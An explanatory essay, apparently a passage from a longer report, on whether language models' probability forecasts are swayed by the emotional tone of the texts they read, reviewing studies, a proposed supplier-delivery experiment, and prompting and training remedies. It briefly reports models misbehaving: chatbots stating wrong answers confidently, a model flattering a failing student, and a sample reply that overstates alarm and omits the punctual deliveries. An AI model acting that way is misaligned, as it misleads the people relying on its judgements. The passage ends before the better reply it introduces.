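Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, gave 44 students in Germany a description of a man drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description contained little useful information about his job but mentioned hobbies such as mathematical puzzles. Students who thought a psychologist had written it gave a 76% chance that he was an engineer. Those who thought a computer had picked the sentences at random from psychologists' files said 40%, much closer to the 30% share of engineers.

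When the instructions presented the task as a statistics problem, however, the result reversed. Students said 55% when a researcher had written the description and 74% when a computer had picked the sentences, perhaps because they thought a random sample would be representative. Each group had only 11 students, so the figures are rough. Still, an experimenter can't assume that readers will ignore sentences because a computer chose them.

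Some models ignore random labels. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), models gave the probability that one of two options would be better for someone facing an everyday decision. Marking an option as the current choice or the default had no confirmed effect when the prompt said the mark was random. But advice from someone who had studied the person's circumstances moved the probability by more than five points in every set-up.

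Jhang also showed the models a number from a random-number generator before they estimated a quantity. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly ignored the number, although GPT-6.1 Sol probably knew many of the answers already. The estimates of a small model, Qwen3-8B, moved about 95% as far as the random numbers did.

If telling the model about the software removes the effect of tone, the model may have been drawing conclusions about the writer and then stopped. Or the tone may have been distorting its forecast until the prompt drew attention to it, as in the discounting effect. If the effect remains, the evidence is better, because it points to contagion as long as the model understood and believed what it read about the software.

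Explaining the randomisation can make models more accurate. When Gui and Toubia told models that the price was random, their errors in predicting purchases fell by between 1% and more than 60%. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert on customers, which may account for some of the improvement.

The explanation shouldn't sound like a psychology experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that the effect of gain and loss wording on gpt-oss-120B depended on a label in the prompt, and was larger in new scenarios than in textbook ones. The model may have been imitating the usual results of such experiments, or it may have recognised a test. A remark about an email program is less likely to cause either problem.

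### Adding facts and withdrawing the report

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested whether extra facts reduce the effect of gain and loss wording. Six models chose between a safe option and a gamble in situations such as a disease outbreak. In some versions, they could first read two, three or four of seven cards on topics such as cost, timing and reliability.

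Without cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 11 with two cards and to 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four, which is hard to explain as updating.

Even the shrinking gaps are weak evidence of updating, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so reasons to play safe could hardly raise that figure. Those reasons could still raise it under loss wording, which would narrow the gap even if the wording kept its full effect. The prompt format also changed when the models could read cards. A study of supplier reports should add balanced facts and give a comparison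 group the same amount of irrelevant text.

In the extreme case, the facts settle the answer, so the wording adds no evidence. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that even in simple comparisons of numbers, wording pushed models towards particular wrong answers.

To withdraw a report, the manager could tell the model that it was about another supplier and paste in the correct delivery log. Deleting the report instead would test very little, because a model can't react to text that is no longer in the conversation. But the experimenter should delete the model's first forecast, or the model may repeat it to stay consistent. In one study, Marks and Vollberg similarly left models' earlier gambling choices out of the running history.

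Models can also overcorrect when told to disregard something. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to ignore the outcome and predict from the situation alone. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't known it. A withdrawn alarm could similarly leave a forecast too low, and that mistake wouldn't be caused by a lingering mood.

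### A full experiment

A writer's track record is especially useful because it determines how far the forecast should move. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) varied the source but gave no track record. It added notes to the material that a model read before grading another AI system's work. The notes swayed the model more when they came from an expert than from another model, and more when they used "definitely" rather than "might". A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler of the same length. These differences are sensible, but a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from a job title, so the results can't show whether the model moved too far.

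An experiment on supplier reports could separate updating from mood contagion by varying the delivery record (two or four late deliveries in ten), the tone (alarmed or enthusiastic) and the source (a selective writer, a habitual alarmist, or software that picks the tone at random).

For each writer, the prompt would summarise 100 earlier reports about suppliers with the same delivery record as this one. Fifty came before late deliveries and fifty before punctual ones. The selective writer sounded alarmed before 30 of the late deliveries and 20 of the punctual ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The habitual alarmist sounded alarmed before 45 of each, a ratio of 1. The delivery records are kept the same because otherwise the ratio would partly measure how bad the records were.

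The control would be a delivery log from a database, followed by a neutral passage on a topic such as the warehouse's opening hours. This passage should be as long as the emotional text it replaces, since irrelevant text can itself change a model's confidence. A calm report from the selective writer would not work as a control, because that writer's calm is evidence of punctuality.

Suppose the record shows four late deliveries in ten, and the model answers 43% after the control and 53% after every alarmed report.

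| Source of the tone | Control | After alarm | Justified forecast | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective writer | 43% | 53% | 53% | None |
| Habitual alarmist | 43% | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Software, at random | 43% | 53% | 43% | 10 points |

The same ten-point rise is correct for the selective writer and entirely contagion for the other two sources. For other starting points, the experimenter can calculate

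contagion factor = (odds after the alarmed report / odds after the control) / likelihood ratio for the tone

A factor of 1 means no contagion. Here the factor is (1.125/0.75)/1.5 = 1 for the selective writer and (1.125/0.75)/1 = 1.5 for the other two. The formula starts from the model's own answer to the control, so a mistake about the ten deliveries isn't counted as an effect of tone. For example, if the model had answered 50% after the control, the selective writer's alarm would justify an answer of 60%.

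A model could still get the wrong factor because it is bad at using track records. To test for this, some prompts could replace the alarm with a tick in a box marked "A", which the habitual alarmist has used just as often before late deliveries as before punctual ones. If the tick also raises the forecast by ten points, the model is misreading the track record. If only the emotional text raises it, the tone is causing the increase.

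The other tests can use the same reports. The experimenter would ask each extra question in a fresh copy of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. In some copies, the experimenter would ask about an unrelated event or the chance of being on time, and in others, they would add facts or withdraw the report.

The experimenter also has to check that each version of a report contains the same facts. Researchers often have models write the versions, and models can change more than the tone. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people judged that between 74% and 100% of emotional rewrites of arguments kept the original reasoning, depending on the model that wrote them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models revising essays increased both positive language (by 37–54%) and negative language (by 24–38%), so even a rewrite meant to be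 neutral may not be. One group of people could list the facts in each version while another rates its tone.

The experiment needs repeated samples because a model's answers vary by chance. If they vary as much as in Jhang's hearsay study and follow a bell curve, averaging 20 answers to each version leaves a standard error on the difference between versions of about 0.6 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and two to three points for two small models. More samples can't make up for too few reports, though. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their models 11,519 times but used only four scenarios, and they note that their intervals are of little use for predicting results in new ones.

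The experimenter should measure stated and internal confidence in separate requests and keep the question format constant. Jhang asked for several estimates of a probability that the facts fully determined. Also asking for a weight on each estimate widened the gap between the answers under positive and negative wording by 3.9 points.

Finally, scoring the forecasts requires outcomes. With simulated suppliers, the experimenter sets the chance of lateness and so knows the correct forecast. Resolved real-world questions can show whether the result holds outside the simulation, but they may be less informative. Only three of Khandoga and colleagues' 65 questions about territory resolved "yes", so they mainly compared forecasts with market prices, which had overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points.

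### Errors that cancel out

An overall calibration score can miss mood contagion when gloomy and cheerful texts push forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose 100 deliveries come from dependable suppliers, who are late 30% of the time, and 100 from unreliable ones, who are late 50% of the time. The model reads gloomy reports about the dependable suppliers and cheerful reports about the unreliable ones. The tone carries no information, but gloom raises the model's forecast of lateness from 30% to 40%, and cheer lowers it from 50% to 40%. Since 40% of all 200 deliveries are late, the model looks well calibrated overall.

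The model then forecasts 40% for every delivery, and 80 of the 200 (40%) are late. The expected calibration error is zero, although every forecast is off by ten percentage points. The Brier score is 0.24, barely worse than the 0.23 it would have been without the effect of tone. If the model had read both kinds of report about every supplier, the calibration error would be five points, half the actual error in each forecast.

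Separating the forecasts by tone shows that they are ten points too high on average after gloomy reports and ten points too low after cheerful ones. The direction of each error matters as well as its size. Cho and Koshiyama point out that the same calibration error can come from a model that is always optimistic, always pessimistic, or neither.

### Which tests have researchers run?

*Framing Matters* (2026) criticises earlier research on models for mixing framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. This criticism is fair for the spin and war-news experiments, in which the facts changed along with the tone. The table shows which of the six tests the main studies at least partly include.

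| Study | What changed | Test included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Spin and some facts | Warning about the tone, but not that it was random | Smaller effect |
| Zhou and Zhang | Emotional headlines and a figure | Added facts | Effect shrank by 54–80% |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Gain or loss wording | Added facts | Smaller gaps in most cases |
| Jhang, hearsay study | Stated fact or hearsay | Source, without a track record | Hearsay moved 13 of 15 set-ups less |
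| *Grounded but Not Immune* | Source and certainty of a note | Source, without a track record | Experts and "definitely" had more effect |
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy of a source on coin tosses | Track record | One of six models used it sensibly |
| Khandoga and colleagues | News and other material | Reversed question | The bias remained |
| Cho and Koshiyama | Good or bad outcome in the question | Reversed question | All 16 models were inconsistent |
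| Zhou | Fear added to activations | Unrelated judgement | More buildings labelled unsafe |
| Ho and colleagues | Imagined emotional scene | Unrelated task | No significant average effect |
| Jhang, multi-estimate study | Random or informed labels, known outcomes and wording | Randomness, withdrawal and complete facts | Varied by model and task |

The strongest evidence that mood spreads to unrelated judgements comes from steering a model's activations rather than from changing the text it reads. Tak and colleagues also found that steering Qwen3's activations toward disgust made it condemn people in moral stories more harshly, although it still judged more harmful acts more severely than less harmful ones.

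Some studies keep the facts fixed but include none of the six tests. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) had simulated users ask for reassurance about hasty decisions, such as leaving an office job to write full time with a side income of about $75 a month. When the users expressed emotion, five of six models endorsed the decisions more often, and longer conversations didn't explain the difference. The sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change. The models may have become more optimistic about the users' plans, or they may have wanted to comfort them. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* doesn't settle the same question about models' verdicts on moral disputes.

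Jhang's multi-estimate study comes closest to running several of the tests together, but it did not vary emotional tone. Li and colleagues gave models a source's track record but no emotional text. None of the studies in the table gives a model both an emotional report and its writer's track record, so none can show how much of a shift in confidence the tone justified.

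## Can prompting or training reduce the pull of tone?

Prompts can reduce the effect of tone on a model, but in most tests much of the effect remains. Training can correct larger errors, but it requires access to the model's weights and many examples with known answers. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on spin, optimism and overreaction to recent data, and hardly at all on text that sounds more alarmed but reports the same facts.

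Making a model respond less to tone doesn't always improve its forecasts. After reading the supplier report with the alarmed tone, the model should forecast 53% if the writer is selective about raising alarm and 43% if the writer is a habitual alarmist. A remedy that makes it answer 43% in both cases removes the mood contagion but also discards the evidence in a selective writer's tone.

### Warnings and instructions

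Yun and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the effect of spin in medical abstracts. The first gave the model the correct verdict on whether the abstract contained spin, and the second gave it the model's own earlier verdict. The third asked the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply. The table shows how much higher, on the ten-point scale, the models rated treatments after spun abstracts than after neutral ones.

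| Prompt | Cancer abstracts | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Model's own earlier verdict | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Some reduction |

The models' own verdicts probably helped less because they were often wrong, especially outside cancer research, where only 60% were right. Asking the models to look for spin first brought the gap on cancer abstracts close to the clinicians' 0.71, and it requires only a longer prompt.

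A smaller gap between the ratings given after spun and neutral abstracts doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate. Looking for spin lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the screening method from 7 to 4 after the spun abstract. It also lowered the rating from 3 to 2 after the neutral abstract, which had no spin to correct for.

General warnings have helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, a drop they count as about a third of its ten-point lean. The comparison is rough because the lean combines the answers to two questions, while they report a single average.

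*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a forecast, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions. Asking the models to consider first how often similar events happen improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.014, too little to rule out chance. A warning against overconfidence made no difference. Asking the models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030 and moved their forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for the plain request. Telling a model to apply the likelihood-ratio rule may therefore worsen its forecasts if it invents ratios that are too strong.

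A prompt about base rates (how often such events happen) may help more when a model has news to read. Lu and Zhang gave one version of their small forecaster a prompt that stressed base rates and told it to discount speculative coverage. Its average forecast fell from 49% to 39% and its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184. This version also kept at most five articles per question instead of ten and applied a stricter test of relevance, so we can't attribute the improvement to the prompt alone. The modified version still did worse than the same model with no news. When the researchers added five balanced articles, its forecasts rose by 7 points, compared with 4 for the version without the prompt, so the changes didn't make it less sensitive to extra coverage.

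### Changing the input or correcting the output

Lu and Zhang also had the model make a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. A single alarming article can hardly move the median, and the number of articles alone no longer raises the forecast. The method requires one extra forecast per article.

The median works well for copied reports but badly for independent ones. Suppose three websites copy the selective writer's alarmed report. The model answers 53% after each copy and 20% with no report, so the median is 53%, which is correct. If three selective buyers had instead each been alarmed by the same delivery record for separate reasons, the correct answer would be 72%, but the median would still be 53%.

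Another option is to rewrite a report neutrally before the model judges it. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that does this for sensational text, to protect human readers. GPT-4.1-mini replaces the sensational words while trying to keep the same information, and a second program checks whether the new version contradicts the original. This check can miss omissions, because a rewrite that left out the supplier's broken van, for example, would not contradict the original.

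Yun and colleagues' second set of abstracts in effect tests neutral rewriting, since GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions by following instructions meant for human editors. Ratings were lower after these versions, so rewriting can change a judgement, but this doesn't show that it makes the judgement more accurate. The model needs explicit instructions to remove spin. When models only summarised these abstracts in plain language, treatments from the spun versions still scored 0.80 to 1.70 points higher. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models revising essays added even more emotional language when they had no feedback from a human expert.

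Rewriting a text in a neutral tone, even perfectly, removes any information the tone carried. A note on the original tone and the writer's habits would preserve that information, but the model would then have to weigh it properly.

A developer can also correct the forecast after the model has made it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trained a small program on outcomes and human forecasts to adjust a model's answers, which improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. This takes little compute and doesn't require the model's weights. But a program whose only input is the stated number can't undo mood contagion that raises some forecasts and lowers others, because it makes the same adjustment to a forecast that a gloomy tone raised to 40% and one that a cheerful tone lowered to 40%.

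### Fine-tuning against overreaction

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, has corrected one forecasting error that prompts barely reduced. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B sequences of 40 numbers and asked it to forecast the next two, then to forecast again after each new number appeared. In one type of sequence, each number was independent of the one before, but the model still forecast another high number after a high one. When it raised a forecast by 10 units, the actual number fell short of the new forecast by about 4.6 units on average.

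A prompt that described this error and warned the model against it reduced the shortfall only to 4.4 units. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" left the shortfall at 4.7. Gao and colleagues then trained the model on about 30,000 examples, each paired with the mathematically best forecast. The shortfall dropped to 0.7 units, too small to distinguish from zero. The training cost a few hundred dollars. It kept the original weights frozen and added a component that is typically less than 1% of the model's size.

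Similar training might stop a model from overreacting to a supplier's latest failures. But the experiment used only numbers, and its success depended on knowing the best forecast in every case. With simulated suppliers, an experimenter could also work out the best forecast for reports that differ in tone, because they would know how far each writer's alarm should move it.

When the best forecast is unknown, a developer can train the model on actual outcomes. Gao and colleagues did this with share prices. Before training, a return 10 points higher in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by 3.9 points. After training on returns from 2001 to 2011, the same increase lowered the forecast by 1.2 points, because recent winners in those years had tended to fall back. This change is useful only while recent winners keep falling back.

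### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to how good its outputs are, can also train it on outcomes. If the reward is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the model does best by using tone exactly as far as it predicts the outcome. Suppose the probability of a late delivery, given everything in the report, is p, and the model states q. Its squared error is (1 − q)² if the delivery is late and q² if it is on time, so the expected penalty is

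p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Because p is the probability given the whole report, it already includes whatever the tone reveals, and nobody has to tell the model the likelihood ratio for either writer. After the selective writer's alarm, p is 53%. A model that ignores the alarm and answers 43% adds 0.10² = 0.010 to its expected penalty, and one that overreacts and answers 60% adds 0.07² = 0.005. After the habitual alarmist's report, p is 43%, and answering 53% adds 0.010.

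But this only works for the kinds of reports in the training data. Over the whole of training, the penalty the model can avoid is

Σ (share of training reports of type x) × (q(x) − p(x))²

where p(x) is how often deliveries were late after reports of that type. A type of report that never appears has a share of zero, so the model loses nothing by answering it badly. The meaning of a tone can also change. A model that trained only on selective writers would learn to answer 53% after an alarmed report. If the manager then gave it reports by habitual alarmists, with nothing to distinguish them, it would still answer 53% when it should answer 43%. What was appropriate updating in training would have become mood contagion. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training stated confidence, proves a similar result about scoring rules and likewise assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution.

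When a model chooses both an answer and a confidence, the reward must also keep it from choosing an answer it knows is wrong just to state an accurate confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give one point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. If the model honestly states its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score would break this, because the expected reward would be 0 for an answer the model knew was wrong and −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right.

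Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions using accompanying paragraphs, often after removing one or both of the paragraphs it needed. Its calibration error was 0.37 when training rewarded only correct answers and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.21, which was lower than the original model's 0.40 but much higher than its error on the questions it had trained on.

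This kind of training also works for predictions about future events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training with each of five scoring rules improved both the Brier score and the calibration error on 965 questions not used in training.

Training with a reward can improve a model's confidence ratings more than training on examples. In LoVEC, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to rate its confidence in each sentence it wrote. On biographies, which were not part of the training, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.212 when they only asked for its confidence, 0.166 after training on examples of correct ratings, and 0.085 after training with a reward. The model seems to have learned from the examples which numbers to copy, and from the reward that a rating of 9 is closer to 10 than a rating of 2 is.

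However, outcomes are a noisy training signal. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If an unlikely delay follows a report written in an alarmed tone, training rewards the model for giving that tone too much weight. Training for accuracy can also conflict with training for calibration, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026).

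### Training a model to ignore tone

A more direct approach is to train a model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues used this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to cues such as leading questions. A developer could train a model to give the same forecast after calm and alarmed versions of a report, but the model would then also ignore the selective writer's alarm.

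Tests with hints suggest that this would happen. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Afterwards, the models followed wrong hints less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence. Only 20% of the hints in training were correct, so ignoring them was sensible. But the method would still train models to ignore hints if most were correct, because it always rewards the model for behaving as if there were no hint. Gupta and colleagues also tried making the training answers for one version depend on whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect.

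The training also carried over poorly to other prompts. Every hint in training came before the question. In one comparison, the training removed 82% of the harmful effect of hints placed before the answer options but only 17% of the effect of hints placed after them. A model trained on reports that open in an alarmed tone might still overreact to that tone in the last sentence.

### Steering compared with asking

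Steering can make a smaller, more gradual correction than an instruction. In Chen and colleagues' study of company news, Gemma 2 called 67.6% of stories positive. Suppressing a positive-sentiment feature gradually lowered that share to 58.4%. Telling the model to be less optimistic lowered it to 0.2% or less, and the model called almost every story negative.

Suppressing the feature seems to have reclassified mainly borderline stories. The average same-day share return rose from 0.95% to 1.05% for stories the model called positive, and from −0.94% to −0.67% for those it called negative. Both averages would rise if the weakest "positive" stories moved to the negative group. Steering slightly improved the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, but the strongest instructions to be more or less optimistic lowered it from 4.24 to 1.67 or less.

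Steering requires access to the model's activations, and someone has to find the right feature and choose how far to suppress it. It also applies the same correction to every text. A model steered away from optimism would give higher forecasts of lateness after every supplier report. This would help if a cheerful report had lowered its forecast too far, but it would make the error worse after a gloomy one.

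## What should a model say when its sources are alarmed or enthusiastic?

A developer who could adjust a model's response to tone at will would still have to decide what the model should say after reading the alarmed supplier report. The model could judge only the facts, treat the writer's tone as evidence to the extent that it predicts lateness, report whatever confidence it has, or pass the tone on and let the purchasing manager judge. There is a good case for each policy, and some suit different tasks.

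### Four policies

A model that ignores tone gives two managers the same forecast when their reports contain the same facts, and writers can't raise that forecast by sounding more alarmed. It also loses very little accuracy when the writer is unknown. Alarm from an unknown writer should raise the forecast only from 43% to 46%, so staying at 43% adds about 0.001 to the expected squared error. Overreacting and answering 55% adds about 0.008. Ignoring tone reduces accuracy more when the writer is known. Alarm from a selective writer justifies 53%, and a model that stays at 43% discards information the manager may have no other way to get.

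In principle, the most accurate policy is to give tone as much weight as its predictive value warrants. This gives the same answer as ignoring tone when the writer is a habitual alarmist, and a better answer when the writer sounds alarmed only selectively. But it requires the writer's track record, which the model rarely has. If the model guesses the likelihood ratio instead, it can defend almost any forecast. It could answer 60% after the alarmed report and explain that the writer probably had good reason to worry, which amounts to assuming a ratio of 2.

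The argument for reporting whatever confidence the model has is that doing so is honest. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue that a model should sound as certain as it is. Suppose alarmed sources have raised a model's internal probability of lateness to 60%, but the model reports 43% because the facts support that figure. If the manager also lets the model place backup orders, it may order as though the risk were 60%, and the manager won't know why.

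This policy covers how to report an estimate and leaves open how to form one, so a model can follow it whether it ignores tone or uses it. The policy is harder to apply when a model has reason to think that alarm has distorted its estimate. The model should then revise the estimate and report the new one. If its internal confidence doesn't change, it can give the manager both figures and admit that it can't justify the difference.

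When a model summarizes a buyer's alarmed message for a manager, it makes sense to pass on the alarm, because the manager may know the buyer better than the model does. The manager may remember that this buyer panics every month, or has never complained before, but can't use that knowledge if the model leaves the alarm out. If the model repeats the alarm in its own voice, though, the manager can't tell whether the model reached the same judgment or is only repeating the buyer's. The model can avoid this by writing "the buyer calls the deliveries a nightmare" instead of "the deliveries are a nightmare".

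### Translating, summarising and forecasting

Much of the disagreement between these policies disappears once we know what the manager asked for. A translation should keep the tone, so a "nightmare" in English should still be a nightmare in French. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells models that are translating or reformatting a text to change only what the user asked them to change.

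A summary can convey the alarm in a few words by attributing it to the buyer. The attribution is especially important when another model will forecast from the summary without seeing the original. Yun and colleagues found that spin in a source can carry over into the summary.

A forecast is the model's own judgement, so the model should treat a source's tone only as evidence. If the manager asks for both a summary and a forecast, the model can report that the buyer is alarmed and still answer 43%, because this buyer is always alarmed.

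Ignoring tone and using it still conflict as policies when a model has to forecast from a report by someone it knows little about. Ignoring tone seems the better default there. The forecast then moves about three points less than is justified, but a model that tries to use tone could easily overshoot by more than that. A model with a good track record should use tone.

### Should a model lean gloomy when harm is possible?

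If a late delivery might stop a factory and an unnecessary backup order wastes only a little money, the manager has a reason to order the backup even when the probability of a delay is low. The manager can make that decision using the model's actual estimate, so the model doesn't need to overstate the risk for safety.

Suppose a more reliable supplier has a 10% chance of delivering late. A late delivery would cost the factory $10,000, and a backup order that prevents the whole loss costs $500. The manager should place the backup order if the expected loss is greater than its cost:

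probability of lateness × $10,000 > $500

This is true for any probability above 5%. In general,

threshold for acting = cost of the precaution / loss it prevents

At a 10% risk, the backup order is worth placing because it saves $1,000 on average and costs $500. Calling the risk 40% would not improve that decision, and it could lead to a bad one later if no backup supplier were available and the only alternative were a $3,000 express courier.

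| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Correct forecast of 10% | Inflated forecast of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup order | $500 | 5% | Buy | Buy |
| Express courier | $3,000 | 30% | Don't buy | Buy |

A manager who trusted the inflated forecast would pay $3,000 to avoid an average loss of $1,000. If the manager already acts at low probabilities, the inflated forecast would add the same caution a second time. If the model gives deliveries a 40% chance of being late and only 10% of them are, the manager will learn to discount its warnings, including those for which 40% is accurate.

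Busy people might ignore a 10% risk stated without alarm and never calculate whether it is worth acting on. The model can do that calculation for them. It can report that the chance of a late delivery is about 10% and that the backup order is still worth placing because it costs $500 and would prevent a $10,000 loss. If the manager's software can show only a warning light, the light can come on at 5%, as long as everyone understands that it means "order a backup" and not "the delivery will be late".

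Uncertainty about the risk doesn't justify a more pessimistic forecast either. If a model thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, its probability is still 10%, and the backup order has the same expected value as before. The model should mention the range, since the manager may be able to narrow it with a phone call. If a model's past forecasts have been too low, it should raise its new ones to correct the error, whether or not the outcome is harmful.

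A model is more likely to sound too pessimistic when it states a chance in words rather than numbers, because people take "possible" to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse. If it estimates a 10% chance of a delivery delay that could stop a factory, and writes "a delay is possible", readers may think the chance is higher than 10%.

A model can separate the probability from its advice and still give advice that depends on wording. Wording a choice as a gain or a loss can change the recommendation even when the prompt states the probability, probably by changing how much risk the model will accept. In a follow-up test, Zhang and colleagues put the probability into one standard form, and the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

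### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, asks for uncertainty that is calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning. It also asks Claude not to convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". These requirements usually agree, but they can conflict when a source's mood affects Claude's confidence. If a gloomy report has pushed Claude's estimate to 60% without good reason, stating that estimate honestly meets the second requirement but fails the first.

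Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through "selective emphasis" or "deceptive framing", even if every statement is true. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. So it could call a dangerous fault alarming, but it could not try to worry the manager by listing a supplier's four late deliveries and leaving out the six that arrived on time.

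The rule of thumb in OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The more harm a wrong answer could cause, the more explicit the model should be. This fits the supplier example, where higher stakes are a reason to state the uncertainty more clearly but not to change the probability.

By default, OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and to give percentages only on request. A manager who asks "how likely?" has arguably requested a percentage. OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking suits questions with a known answer, such as the capital of Australia, better than a forecast of 43%, which a single delivery can't prove right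 or wrong.

OpenAI's closest rule on tone is that the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so a panicking manager should get the same forecast as a calm one. The manager's panic could also be evidence, perhaps because the manager has just spoken to the driver. But a model can ask the manager what prompted the panic, whereas it usually can't question whoever wrote a report.

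OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises, so some of this guidance may have changed.

Models don't always follow such guidance. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a model falling short of OpenAI's principle "Be rationally optimistic", under which models should give clear-headed support but don't have to put a cheerful spin on things. A student who kept failing asked for a message guaranteeing success to anyone who stayed hopeful, and the model wrote that success was "bound to come your way".

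### How confident wording affects readers

Chatbots have often sounded sure when they were wrong. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025 in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its replies.

Confident wording can make readers less likely to object. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation from a model of why the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable or unacceptable. About three quarters of the explanations contained a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The researchers also randomly varied the wording, using "might" and "seems" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "clear" in the confident one. Participants said whether the reasoning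 contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error but made no clear difference to agreement or trust. The gap between hedged and neutral wording was small enough that it could be due to chance.

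The first column probably includes the explanations without a planted error, since every figure in it falls between the error-report rates for the two kinds of explanation. People reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations without a planted error and in about 58% of the flawed ones on average. So confident wording may have made people less likely to report errors in both sound and flawed explanations, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

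In either case, fewer people challenged the model. Park and colleagues found that people who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 from people who saw a flawless explanation, while those who noticed the error rated it 1.99. The study didn't test whether anyone relied on the model for a real decision, and a supplier forecast is easier to check against facts than a moral verdict.

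Hedging may also protect trust over time. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged held up better. They also report that people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers. That supports giving the manager a figure, preferably a round one, because listeners take "53%" to be more precise than "just over 50%".

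### Two replies to the manager

Suppose the manager pastes in the alarmed report, along with the selective writer's earlier reports, and asks how likely the next delivery is to be late. A model that absorbs the alarm might reply:

> This supplier's deliveries have become a nightmare. Four have arrived late, one of them by six days, and the situation is clearly out of control. You should expect the next delivery to be late and act immediately.

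The reply gives no probability and leaves out the six punctual deliveries. It presents the buyer's "nightmare" as the model's own finding, and its use of "clearly" may discourage the manager from checking. It also recommends action without considering what that would cost.

A better reply would be:

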